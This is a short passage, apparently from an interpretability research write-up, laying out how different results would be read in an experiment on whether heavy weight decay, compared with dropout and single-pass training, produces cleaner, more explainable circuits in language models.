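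If the heavily decayed models had smaller and more explainable circuits than both the dropout models and the one-pass models, this would be strong evidence that the toy recipe also favors clean solutions in language models. If the dropout models were just as explainable, reduced overfitting in general would be a better explanation than decay. If all four kinds of model were equally hard to explain, heavy decay over a few dozen passes would not be enough to produce clean solutions. The remaining possible explanations for the difference from toy networks would be that the toy recipe uses far more passes and that no single rule predicts text.
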